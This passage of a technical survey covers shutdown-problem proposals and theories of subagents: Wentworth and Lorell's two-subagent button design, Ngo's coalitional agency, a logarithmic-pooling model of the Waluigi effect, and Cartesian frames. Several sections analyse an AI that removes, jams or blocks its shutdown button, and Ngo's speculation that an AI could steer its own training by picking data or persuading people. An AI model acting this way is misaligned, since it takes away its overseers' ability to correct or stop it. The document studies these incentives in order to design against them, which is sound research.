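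### Two subagents and one button

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) suggested another design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. The AI should pursue one goal while the button is unpressed and another once someone has pressed it. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls these the on-goal and the off-goal. Wentworth and Lorell give each goal its own subagent. Both subagents have to approve whatever the AI does, and if they disagree, it takes a default action. In the simplest version, the AI acts once, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the AI acts again.

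The subagents plan with different assumptions about the button:

- The working subagent maximizes E[u₁ | do(unpressed)].
- The shutdown subagent maximizes E[u₂ | do(pressed)].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utility functions for the two goals. The do-operator, from the study of causation, sets the button's state by a hypothetical intervention and cuts it off from its usual causes. The working subagent plans as though the button will stay up no matter what anyone does, and the shutdown subagent plans as though it will go down no matter what.

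Since the subagents are sure of opposite outcomes, they can make a bet that neither expects to lose. The working subagent gets full control if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent gets full control if someone does. Until then, each can veto anything it considers worse than the default action. For example, the shutdown subagent would normally veto a successor AI that ignored the button. Neither has a reason to tamper with the button, because each assumes that nothing can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of this last claim.

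A reader's example shows why the do-operator matters. It has three equally likely cases: someone presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI controls it. Both subagents get 0 in the first two cases. In the third, the working subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6. Suppose that, instead of using the do-operator, each subagent averages over only the cases in which the button ends up as it assumes. If the AI presses the button in the third case, the working subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects −3. If it leaves the button alone, they expect 3 and 0, so both agree that the AI should keep the button up. Thornley's agent gains from its robot in much the same way, by changing which cases count towards an average. With the do-operator, neither subagent thinks the AI's choice in the third case affects the button, so they gain nothing from the agreement.

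### What the subagents leave unprotected

The subagents don't try to keep the button working. The shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing it, because it assumes that the button will be pressed anyway. Neither subagent would necessarily object to a plan that killed the operators as a side effect. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and also that it is difficult to get both subagents to agree with people about what counts as pressing the button. They also assume that neither subagent can escape the arrangement and act on its own.

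Another problem is that if the default action is to do nothing, which seems safe, it may suit the shutdown subagent perfectly, and the subagent will then veto everything else. Its utility function would have to make useful work attractive to it too. One commenter thought it would also veto investments, since it would bear the losses now and expects to be off before the benefits arrive. The reply was that this depends on how the designers write its utility function.

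The AI would also make terrible bets. The working subagent would bet at any odds that the operators won't press the button, even against an outsider who knows they are about to. One suggested remedy was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning money from the other two. It isn't clear whether this would restore the AI's incentive to influence the button.

To handle a button that people can press at many different times, Wentworth and Lorell would add a subagent for each time. One critic thought extending the method to all the instructions people might give would require far too many vetoes. If a thousand subagents each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a plan, the plan would have about a 0.004 percent chance of approval. Another reader replied that subagents for nearly identical times would want nearly identical things, so their vetoes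 wouldn't be independent.

A reader also argued that the combined AI violates independence. The reply drew on *Why Not Subagents?*, which suggests that the two subagents should merge into a single expected utility maximizer. The probability this maximizer assigned to a button press would depend mostly on each subagent's bargaining power rather than on evidence about what people will do.

Another reader asked whether the design would still work if each subagent were only 99.99 percent sure about the button. Suppose the working subagent thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the button works normally and that, if it does, the operators will press it half the time. If shutdown would mean a million fewer paperclips, removing the button gains this subagent an expected 50 paperclips. The shutdown subagent, if equally unsure, has a reason to veto the removal. But it also has a reason to cause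 a press, which the working subagent will veto. Like John and David, they can both gain by trading vetoes. The shutdown subagent would let the AI block the button in some situations, and the working subagent would let it press the button in others. If both were completely sure, neither would gain from such a trade.

It may be hard to keep a capable AI planning with an assumption that its own observations contradict. The subagents don't have to believe the assumption, since the do-operator can be part of how they plan, but the AI must not correct it. Thornley counts it as an advantage that his proposal needs no such assumption, because a neutral agent can know exactly how to avoid shutdown and still not give up anything to do so.

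## Can a neural network be analysed as a coalition of subagents?

In Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown proposal, designers deliberately put two subagents into an AI. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suspects that advanced AI systems may contain subagents even if nobody puts them there. He calls such a system a coalitional agent.

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) starts with the difficulty of keeping a goal when your picture of the world changes. For example, a medieval believer wants above all for his soul to reach heaven, then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could drop the goal, replace it with a related one such as avoiding torture in this life, or keep acting on increasingly strange hypotheticals in which God does exist. Ngo expects intelligent agents to protect their old goals to some degree, but also to reorganise them into a simpler system.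 An agent that only simplified its goals might end up with a single goal that people would find pointless, such as filling the universe with copies of a tiny shape.

Ngo treats the conflict as bargaining. He assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after themselves, and that the wish to tidy up is another party to the bargain. He also assumes that outside pressures affect each party's bargaining position but don't determine the outcome.

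Ngo grants that all of this is open to doubt. A subagent that is a whole worldview might understand its situation, but a small part of a network probably won't. Training also changes a network without needing its agreement, although Ngo thinks an AI could influence its own training by selecting the data, choosing what to explore, or persuading people. And nothing obviously enforces a deal between subagents. A much smarter later version of the agent may regret an earlier version's promise. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises should expect its future selves to break its own. If such deals hold, a subagent that shares human values might gain influence over the others simply because it could warn people about them.

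### Why not add up the utilities?

In 2025 Ngo sketched a theory that would apply at every scale, from the parts of a mind to companies and countries. He argued that merging subagents into a single utility maximizer is too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. Harsanyi's theorem requires the merged agent to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, so it gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe could decide who does.

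A reader replied that this shouldn't bother Alice. If cake is sometimes cheaper to provide for her and sometimes for Bob, they can agree in advance to give it all to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both can expect more cake than an even split would give them. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that each would then have a reason to lie about costs. Whoever learned that no more cake was coming would also have a reason to back out.

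He would rather have subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions, preferably one that each does best by following honestly. When two people share a cake by the rule "I cut, you choose", neither has to trust the other. Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of an agent's thinking:

- Subagents would settle beliefs in a prediction market, betting on what will happen, as Dana and Erik did on the weather. Each could specialize in what it knows best, and any subagent that noticed an inconsistency in the prices could profit by correcting it.
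- They would choose actions by auction, because a plan usually needs control over many actions at once. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward its plan earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 has no reason to bid 8.
- They would vote on values, since no later observation can show which values were right. Ngo favours random ballots, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 7. Voting for their favourites gives each an expected 5, so both do better by switching to the compromise. A drawback is that subagents may start with extreme demands to win concessions.

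Ngo conjectures that utility maximizers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. He has no proof and describes the work as vague and tentative.

One critic doubted that such a coalition would last, because its members could choose a leader at random, much like Dai's two AIs with their coin toss, and so turn into an ordinary utility maximizer. Ngo answered that a random leader is far from the best arrangement available. Suppose two subagents share four cakes, and each one's utility is the square root of the number it gets. With a random leader, each has a half chance of getting all four cakes, for an expected utility of 1. An even split gives each a utility of about 1.41.

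But a maximizer of their summed utilities would also split these cakes evenly. Ngo's reply counts against a random leader but not against a merger with negotiated weights, so his case against the merger still depends on the possibility of lying and broken promises. He also conceded that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes do, but argued that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. Another reader expected democracies to lose this advantage once AI can do most human work.

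### A mathematics of agents within agents

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wants a formal theory of agents composed of other agents. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) explains the idea through a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it and few people suspected that mathematics could connect those parts.

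Kulveit requires a theory of subagents to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory must also describe real conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains power at its employees' expense, and represent beliefs and goals. He hopes to apply it to AI systems in which one part tracks helpfulness and another harmlessness, and eventually to define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

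A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* proposed a small model of when a group counts as one agent. A choice shows intent in this model if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the only best choice. For example, two players might each pick heads, tails or a coin toss. Tossing a coin can be a player's only best choice, for instance if she thinks her opponent's move depends on hers. But no utility function over the pair's results makes two coin tosses the only best joint choice, because at least one of the four possible results must be as good as the average, and the pair could choose that result directly. So the pair shows no intent when both players toss coins, even though each player does. If both pick heads, the pair shows intent too.

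### Treating probabilities as preferences

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a formalism that meets Kulveit's first requirement. The formalism represents both individual agents and groups of agents as probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

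The formalism's account of goals comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, someone who wants to be warm in effect predicts that she will be warm, then acts to make the prediction true. So if subagent i gives outcome o the probability P_i(o), Lee and colleagues define its utility for o as log P_i(o). They choose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the expected log-probability of the training text.

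To combine subagents, they average these utilities, using weights β_i that sum to 1, and turn the average back into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling:

P(o) = (1/Z) Π P_i(o)^β_i

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is logarithmic pooling, the weighted geometric mean that Dietrich recommended for groups that update by Bayes' rule. If any subagent gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, so each subagent has a veto, like a committee member with one.

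The rule also fits the way many neural networks produce their outputs. A language model's last layer gives each token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, exponentiating turns that sum into a product with one factor from each part, so the network is pooling logarithmically.

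This formalism averages utilities, which Ngo had objected to. But the group then samples from the pooled distribution instead of choosing the outcome with the highest average, so a pool of Alice and Bob would sometimes give the cake to her and sometimes to him. The formalism leaves out the markets, auctions and votes, and its subagents can't lie or bargain.

### Who gains from joining?

A subagent gains from joining a pool if its expected utility is higher under the pool's distribution P than under its own:

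Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i]

Lee and colleagues call a group strictly unanimous if every member gains. They prove that this is impossible when there are only two outcomes.

Let x_i be the probability that subagent i gives to the first outcome, and let x be the pool's. Under the pool, the subagent's expected utility is x log x_i + (1 − x) log(1 − x_i). Subtracting the same expression with x_i in place of x leaves

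Δ_i = (x − x_i) · log(x_i/(1 − x_i))

The logarithm is positive if the subagent favours the first outcome and negative if it favours the second, so the subagent gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the subagent does. The pool's log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), are a weighted average of the members' log-odds, so when two members differ, x lies strictly between x₁ and x₂. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. If one is exactly undecided, it gains nothing and the other loses.

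Two examples with equal weights illustrate this:

| First member | Second member | Pool | First member's gain | Second member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.79 | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.66 |

With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two subagents with equal weight are choosing a greeting.

| | "Hello" | "Hi" | "Hey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 40/45 | 4/45 | 1/45 |
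| Second subagent | 40/45 | 1/45 | 4/45 |
| Pool | 20/22 | 1/22 | 1/22 |

The geometric means are in the ratio 40 to 2 to 2, which gives the pool's probabilities. For the first subagent, "hello" becomes 2.0 percentage points more likely and "hi" 4.3 points less likely. Its gain is 0.0202 × ln 40 − 0.0434 × ln 4, or about 0.014. We can leave out the division by 45 because the changes in probability sum to zero. "Hey" drops out because ln 1 is zero. By symmetry, the second subagent gains the same amount.

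The general proof uses the same idea. Each subagent is nearly certain of a shared outcome, gives a small probability to its own private outcome, and gives far less to the other subagents' private outcomes. Pooling almost eliminates the private outcomes, and each subagent gains more from the shared outcome than it loses from its private one.

### What kind of gain is this?

The gain can also be written as

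Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. So a member can gain only if the pool is more certain than that member. The first subagent likes "hey" least, and the pool raises the chance of "hey" from 2.2 to 4.5 percent, but the subagent still gains because "hello" becomes more likely.

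It could gain much more without a partner by squaring its own probabilities and rescaling them. It would then say "hello" 99 percent of the time and gain about 0.26, roughly 18 times as much. In one of their proofs, Lee and colleagues show that any subagent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes gains by sharpening its own distribution.

This weakens the link with training. Developers train a language model by scoring its predictions against text that somebody else wrote, which penalises overconfidence. In the formula for the gain, the outcomes come from the pool itself, and a subagent does best if the pool always picks its favourite outcome. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 does well in training if it rains on seven days out of ten, but as an agent in this theory the same forecaster would want it to rain every day.

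Subagents can also gain when they have different favourites. Suppose one subagent gives steak a 40 percent chance, pasta 35 and a burger 25, while another gives tofu 40, pasta 35 and a salad 25. If each gives the other's two non-pasta dishes a chance of one in a billion, the pool almost always chooses pasta, which is neither's favourite, and each gains about 0.03. This looks more like a compromise, although the pool is again more certain than either member.

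When members' favourites conflict more strongly, no choice of weights lets them all gain. Suppose three subagents each assign 98 percent probability to their own favourite word and 1 percent to each of the other two. A subagent gains only if the pool assigns its favourite more than 98 percent, and the pool can do that for at most one word.

Linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities, never produces a strictly unanimous group. Averaging different distributions makes the result more uncertain than its members on average, so the weighted sum of their gains is negative and at least one member must lose. In the greeting example, linear pooling would leave "hello" at 40/45 and give the other greetings 2.5/45 each. Both subagents would lose about 0.046. Linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it choose the outcome, so the theorem supports Ngo's objection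 to random leaders, at least for agents with these utilities.

### Taking a network apart

Any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into as many different subagents as we like. We can also choose some of the subagents first and construct the rest to fit. For example, the greeting pool is also an equal mixture, on the logarithmic scale, of a subagent that says "hi" 91 percent of the time and one that says "hello" 99.7 percent of the time. We therefore learn nothing about what is inside a network by finding such a split.

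Requiring every member to gain rules out that split, because the subagent that prefers "hi" loses heavily, but more than one split still qualifies. The distributions (60, 9, 1)/70 and (60, 1, 9)/70 also pool to (20, 1, 1)/22, and each member gains about 0.03. This lack of a unique split is a problem for Ngo's longer-term plan to search the weights and activations of trained networks for the patterns of interaction that his theory predicts. He hopes that knowing which large subagents are active could explain most of an AI's choices, and that their smaller parts could explain most of the rest. One reader expected current networks to be too messy to have such a neat structure.

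Replacing a subagent with parts that pool to the same distribution leaves the whole group's behaviour unchanged, provided the parts share its weight. But a part can lose from membership even when the original subagent gains. Suppose we split the first greeting subagent into two equal parts, (4, 4, 1)/9 and (400, 4, 1)/405, whose geometric mean is the original subagent. The original gains 0.014. The first part gains about 0.09, but the second loses about 0.42, because it puts almost all its probability on "hello" and the pool puts only 91 percent there.

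More encouragingly, Lee and colleagues prove that if a distribution has a strictly unanimous split, so does every distribution close enough to it. The proof keeps the weights and adjusts each member by the same ratio as the whole, so that the new members pool to the new distribution. Each member's gain changes continuously, so a small enough adjustment can't turn it into a loss. The theorem doesn't specify how small the adjustment must be.

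They also describe a limit on trivial splits, in which the members are slightly altered copies of the whole. They summarise the theorem as saying that such copies can't all gain, but it has an exception that includes the greeting example. If we move the two subagents much closer to the pool, to (22, 1.21, 1)/24.21 and its mirror image, each still gains about 0.0003. The theorem covers only changes that help some members and hurt others to first order. Here the first-order effects are zero for both subagents, and the smaller remaining effects are positive.

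### Luigi and Waluigi

Ngo wanted a successful theory of subagents to explain the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's spiteful double in Nintendo's video games. The claim is that after developers train a language model to be helpful, for instance, it can become easier to get the model to act in the opposite way, often through role-play. Lee and colleagues treat the effect as observed and propose a mechanism for it.

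In their model, the subagents stay the same and only their weights change. For each subagent, they define a profile

v_i(o) = log P_i(o) − E_P[log P_i]

which records how much more or less than average the subagent likes each outcome. Two subagents are opposed if their profiles have a negative covariance under P, written ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, and aligned otherwise. The size of a profile, ‖v_i‖, is its standard deviation. To a first approximation, a change in the weights changes the log-probabilities of the whole by Σ Δβ_i v_i.

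Now raise Luigi's weight by δ, and suppose that the overall change in log-probabilities has a size of at most ε. The theorem states that

Σ_opposed (Δβ_i)⁺ |⟨v_i, v_H⟩| ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − (ε + ‖r‖)‖v_H‖ − Σ_aligned (Δβ_j)⁻ ⟨v_j, v_H⟩

Here H stands for Luigi, a plus sign marks increases in weight, a minus sign marks decreases, and r is the approximation error. The extra weight on Luigi pushes behaviour in his direction. If behaviour moves less than this push alone would move it, either an opposed subagent must have gained weight or an aligned one must have lost some.

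Suppose Luigi replies kindly 99 percent of the time, Waluigi does so 1 percent of the time, and a third subagent replies at random.

| | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Random subagent's weight | Kind replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% | 40% | 86% |
| Luigi takes weight from Waluigi | 55% | 5% | 40% | 91% |
| Luigi takes weight from the random subagent | 55% | 10% | 35% | 89% |
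| Behaviour stays the same | 55% | 15% | 30% | 86% |

Waluigi grows only in the last row, where we require that strengthening Luigi not make the replies kinder. A developer who wants kinder replies would choose one of the rows above it.

Lee and colleagues consider a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed subagent and no aligned subagent loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if ε is small enough. But the weights sum to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose it, Waluigi's weight must fall. The conclusion therefore requires a neutral subagent to lose weight, like the random one in the table. Since their definition counts neutral subagents as aligned, the conditions of the special case, taken literally, contradict each other. The general inequality still holds, and it can also apply when there are several opposed subagents and weight shifts from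 a mildly opposed one to a strongly opposed one.

The paper gives two reasons for limiting how far the model's behaviour can change. First, developers often penalize a model during fine-tuning for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it keeps its abilities. Second, staying close to the original distribution ensures that a strictly unanimous split still exists. But a penalty on change doesn't force training to add weight to Waluigi, because training could use all the permitted change to make replies kinder. The guarantee about nearby splits is also less relevant than it seems, because it keeps the weights fixed and changes the subagents, while the Waluigi theorem keeps the subagents fixed and changes the weights.

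The theorem also does not directly address the Waluigi effect, which it is meant to explain. The effect concerns how a model responds to later prompts, such as a request to play a villain, whereas the theorem compares two sets of weights at a single step. Explaining the effect would require an account of how a prompt changes those weights.

### Bringing out the villain first

Lee and colleagues propose deliberately bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it. They claim that, for the same limit on overall change, this reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone.

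Let A be the set of harmful outcomes, and let g_A be 1 − P(A) for outcomes in A and −P(A) for all others. A small change ΔL in the log-probabilities changes the probability of harm by about ⟨ΔL, g_A⟩. The best change would point opposite to g_A, but changing the weights can only move the log-probabilities in directions that combine the existing profiles. The largest reduction is therefore ε times the length of the part of g_A that lies in those directions.

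Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time. Then g_A has length √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If ε is 0.1 and the existing profiles capture 60 percent of that length, the best first-order reduction is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018, which brings harmful answers down to 8.2 percent. Suppose that training the model to act as Waluigi adds a direction that captures the rest of g_A. The best first-order reduction is then 0.03, which brings harmful answers down to 7 percent.

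The result follows from Pythagoras' theorem if the new direction lies at least partly outside the old ones and the part outside is correlated with harm. A new benevolent persona would work just as well as a villainous one, because a direction can be followed forwards or backwards. The result only compares having an extra means of control with lacking it, so it doesn't show that villains are the best source of one. If fine-tuning can already adjust the probabilities in every direction, a new persona adds nothing.

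The calculation also ignores the drawbacks of the first step. Training a model to behave badly uses up some of the permitted change and may be dangerous, especially if the later suppression is incomplete. The result is also a first-order approximation, so it applies only to small changes, but bringing out a new persona may require a large one.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not correspond to any circuit or recognizable persona in a trained model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only informal names for directions in the mathematics. The paper reports no experiments. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model by both methods, with the same limit on total change, and compare how often each copy gives harmful answers. The limit would have to include the change made while bringing out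 the villain.

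## What are Cartesian frames, and what can be proved with them?

We can split one network into subagents in endless ways, and Lee and colleagues' mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of them. With Cartesian frames, we can similarly choose where to draw the line between an agent and its environment, and the theory describes how the resulting frames relate to each other.

Standard models such as AIXI fix that line in advance, along with the possible actions, the possible observations and the time steps. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation back. This suits Alexei, who acts on his video game through a controller, but Emmy has no controller, and her output might be the movement of her lips, the words she speaks, or their effect on a listener. Demski and Garrabrant call this family of difficulties embedded agency.

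In a 2020 talk, Garrabrant said his theory drew on Hutter's model of agents, game theory, and Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl infers what causes what from statistical relationships between variables. Garrabrant wanted to use the pattern of entries in a table like those of game theory to infer what an agent can do, what it can see, and in what order.

### Reading the umbrella table

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is C = (A, E, ·), where A contains the agent's options (the rows), E contains the environment's states (the columns), and a · e is the world in row a and column e. An option can be a single act or a policy that covers many years.

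Suppose a woman sees the weather before she leaves home and can take an umbrella. She has four policies.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Never carry | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

The theory treats a property, such as "she has an umbrella", as the set S of worlds where it holds. S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it. S is controllable if it is both.

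The woman controls whether she has an umbrella, because she has one in every world in the first row and in none in the second. She also controls whether her equipment suits the weather, as the third and fourth rows show. She can't ensure rain, since every row contains a sunny world. She can ensure that it is raining or she has an umbrella by always carrying one, but she can't prevent this, because no row contains only sunny worlds in which she has no umbrella.

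Observation depends on which conditional policies the agent has. S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that amounts to "if S, do as a₀ does, otherwise do as a₁ does". Formally, a · e equals a₀ · e whenever a · e is in S, and a₁ · e whenever it isn't.

Rain passes this test. If we combine "always carry" and "never carry" in this way, we get the third row or the fourth, depending on the order, and every other combination is also in the table. If the woman had to choose without seeing the weather, she would have only the first two rows, and rain would not be observable.

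If we remove only the last row, because nobody carries an umbrella only when it's sunny, rain is no longer observable. The table now lacks an option for "if it rains, do as 'never carry' does, otherwise do as 'always carry' does", but the woman can still take her umbrella exactly when it rains. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarized the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, calls the criterion very black-or-white. An agent that can condition its choices on the weather in almost every way still doesn't meet it.

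### No agent observes what it controls

The theory's first notable theorem states that no set is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one state.

Suppose S is both controllable and observable, and let e be an environment state. Because S is controllable, some option a₁ always leads into S and some option a₀ always leads outside it. Because S is observable, there is an option a that has the same result as a₀ when a's result is in S, and the same result as a₁ when it isn't. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so S can't be both controllable and observable.

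The impossible option a is like resolving to carry an umbrella if and only if you aren't carrying one. The proof needs at least one column because without columns, every statement about all the entries in a row is trivially true.

The same contradiction arises whenever a single column contains both worlds in S and worlds outside S. So if S is observable, each environment state determines whether S holds, whatever the agent does. The converse is false, because when the woman has to choose without seeing the weather, each column still determines whether it rains, but she can't make her choice depend on it.

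For example, suppose a robot with a shutdown button can work, stop, stop only if its operator presses the button, or stop only if she doesn't. The press is then observable. If we add an option to jam the button, the column where the operator tries to press it contains some worlds with a press and some without, so the press is no longer observable. The theorem implies that any frame in which a robot can respond to the press in every way leaves out the option to tamper, but it doesn't prevent tampering.

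These definitions depart from ordinary usage in extreme cases. A passenger tied up in a windowless van has only one option, to sit there. The van's route counts as observable for her, because any conditional policy she could form from that option is the same option. An agent that faces only one environment state controls every property that holds in some worlds in its table and not in others, but it observes none of them.

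A rare disaster can also remove all of an agent's control. Suppose we add a third column to the umbrella table for a meteor that destroys the Earth before the woman is born. Every row of that column contains the same world. She can't prevent any set that includes this world or ensure any set that leaves it out, so she controls nothing. Deleting the column, which Garrabrant and colleagues call assuming, restores her control. But the frame contains no probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-billion meteor the same way as an even chance of rain.

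### When do two tables describe the same situation?

A morphism translates one frame into another. From C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), it consists of two functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The function g carries options forward, while h carries environment states backward, and both routes must lead to the same world.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway discovers a country road, which she values at 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from her old frame to her new one that matches each road and each kind of weather with itself. No morphism goes the other way, because the country road would need to match a row of sixes in the old table, which has none. Shah describes a morphism as an interface that lets one agent take another's place. The agent that takes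 the other's place is in a sense weaker, though he adds that this comes with many caveats.

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if they match one to one after we delete duplicate rows and columns. Duplicates often appear when we describe the world in less detail. In an example from the paper, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the available food varies.

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
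|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

If we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the rows become 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 2, 2. Deleting the duplicate columns leaves one column for fruit alone and one for fruit with chocolate. The columns no longer distinguish the kind of fruit because it doesn't affect the person's enjoyment.

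Recording less detail can also change what counts as observable. If we record only the weather in the example of the woman who has to choose before she sees it, her two rows become identical, so she effectively has one option and the weather becomes observable.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope these tools will help with a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People decide using simplified descriptions of the world, and the best act in a simplified description may not be the best in a detailed one. Frames let us state exactly how the two descriptions are related, but the paper has no theorem about when the best act is the same in both.

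### Choosing an agent and forming a team

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post in Garrabrant's original series, illustrates the sum of two frames, written C ⊕ D, with a mining robot and a drilling robot. A supervisor picks one robot and chooses its action, while the other robot runs by itself. The rows of the sum are the options of both robots, and its columns are pairs of environment states, one for each robot. If the mining robot has three options and four environment states, and the drilling robot has five and six, the sum has eight rows and 24 columns.

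The supervisor can control something that no robot controls. Garrabrant (2020) claimed otherwise in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, but a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. In a simpler one, one train always goes to Paris and another always goes to Lyon. Neither driver controls whether she ends up in Paris, but a traveller who can choose between the trains does.

The tensor product, C ⊗ D, represents two agents working as a team. In an example from Shah, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the possible worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. This is Alice's frame:

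| | Someone else presses | Nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she can't prevent it. Bob's frame is the same. Together they control the button, so the team's frame has two rows, "press" and "don't press", and one column.

The rows of the tensor product are pairs of options, one for Alice and one for Bob. Each column is a pair of rules. One rule gives the environment state that Bob faces for each choice Alice makes, and the other gives the state that Alice faces for each choice Bob makes. Both rules must lead to the same world for every pair of choices.

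Only two pairs of rules satisfy this condition. In one, each person faces "someone else presses" exactly when the other presses. In the other, each always faces "someone else presses", as if a third person were holding the button down. The tensor product therefore has one column too many. We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's frames alone whether this third person exists. Garrabrant introduced a variant of the product that can leave out such columns. The extra column also disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button.

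### Subagents without utilities

Unlike the members of Wentworth's committees, which have utility functions, a subagent in this theory has only options and an environment. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish additive subagents from multiplicative ones. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like the driver after she has committed to avoiding the country road. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team.

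Suppose Alice and Bob form a team. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, the rest of the world is in state z, and the result is the world f(x, y, z). The team's frame has the pairs (x, y) as rows and the states z as columns. Alice's frame has the choices x as rows and the pairs (y, z) as columns. Both frames describe the same worlds and differ only in whether Bob belongs to the agent or to its environment.

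*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* argues for treating both kinds of subagent primarily as one concept. In the general definition, C is a subagent of D if C's agent and some partners in C's environment jointly determine which option D takes, and D's environment determines the rest of the outcome. For a driver who has made a commitment, the partners have nothing to decide.

A decomposition theorem connects the general definition of a subagent to the two special cases. Every subagent is a team member within an agent that has made a commitment. For example, suppose a company could sell in five countries, but its head of sales works only on France, where she sets the price and the finance director sets the budget. We can first have the company commit to France, then treat the head of sales and the finance director as a team.

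The proof follows the same steps. It uses a commitment to delete every option of D that C's agent and its partners could not produce together. They can produce every option that remains, so C meets the condition for being a team member.

We can also split a single person. Shah imagines that Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. With three recipes and two restaurants, she has five options. We can move the first decision into the environment, which the theory calls externalizing. The remaining agent is the part of Alice that carries out a plan, and it must have a choice ready for either case. It therefore has 3 × 2 = 6 policies, more than Alice's five options, although it controls less.

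The reverse operation, internalizing, gives a decision to the agent. It doesn't always undo externalizing. If we externalize the weather, nothing changes, because the environment already controls the weather. If we then internalize it, we get an agent that controls the weather.

### Time without a clock

A frame has no built-in notion of time, but externalizing provides a substitute. Suppose Alice orders soup or salad, Bob sees her order and picks red or white wine, and Alice then sees the wine and orders fish or steak. At the start, Alice has eight policies, because she can combine either starter with any of four rules for choosing a main course based on the wine. Bob has four policies, because his choice of wine can depend on her starter.

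The wine isn't observable in this 8-by-4 table, since Alice can't make her starter depend on it. If we externalize the starter, the environment has four distinct states, one for each combination of starter and wine. Alice has 16 policies, one for each way to assign a main course to these four states. The wine is now observable, but she no longer controls the starter.

Shah makes the same point with chess. White's first move can't depend on Black's reply, but her second move can. We can represent a game's progress as a sequence of frames, each externalizing one more of White's moves. Garrabrant proved that, along any such sequence, an agent can only lose controllable properties and can only gain observable ones.

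### What the tables leave out

Cartesian frames don't yet include probabilities for the environment's states, which are needed to say that an agent maximizes expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add. The paper also raises questions about alignment, such as whether the members of a group share its values and how many misaligned members a group can tolerate. The theory can't yet be used to answer them because its agents have no values.

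The framework also has no procedure for finding agents in a physical system. Shah demonstrates this with a deliberately odd frame whose agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets may or may not melt.

| | Ice melts | Ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Don't trap sunlight | neutral | cool |

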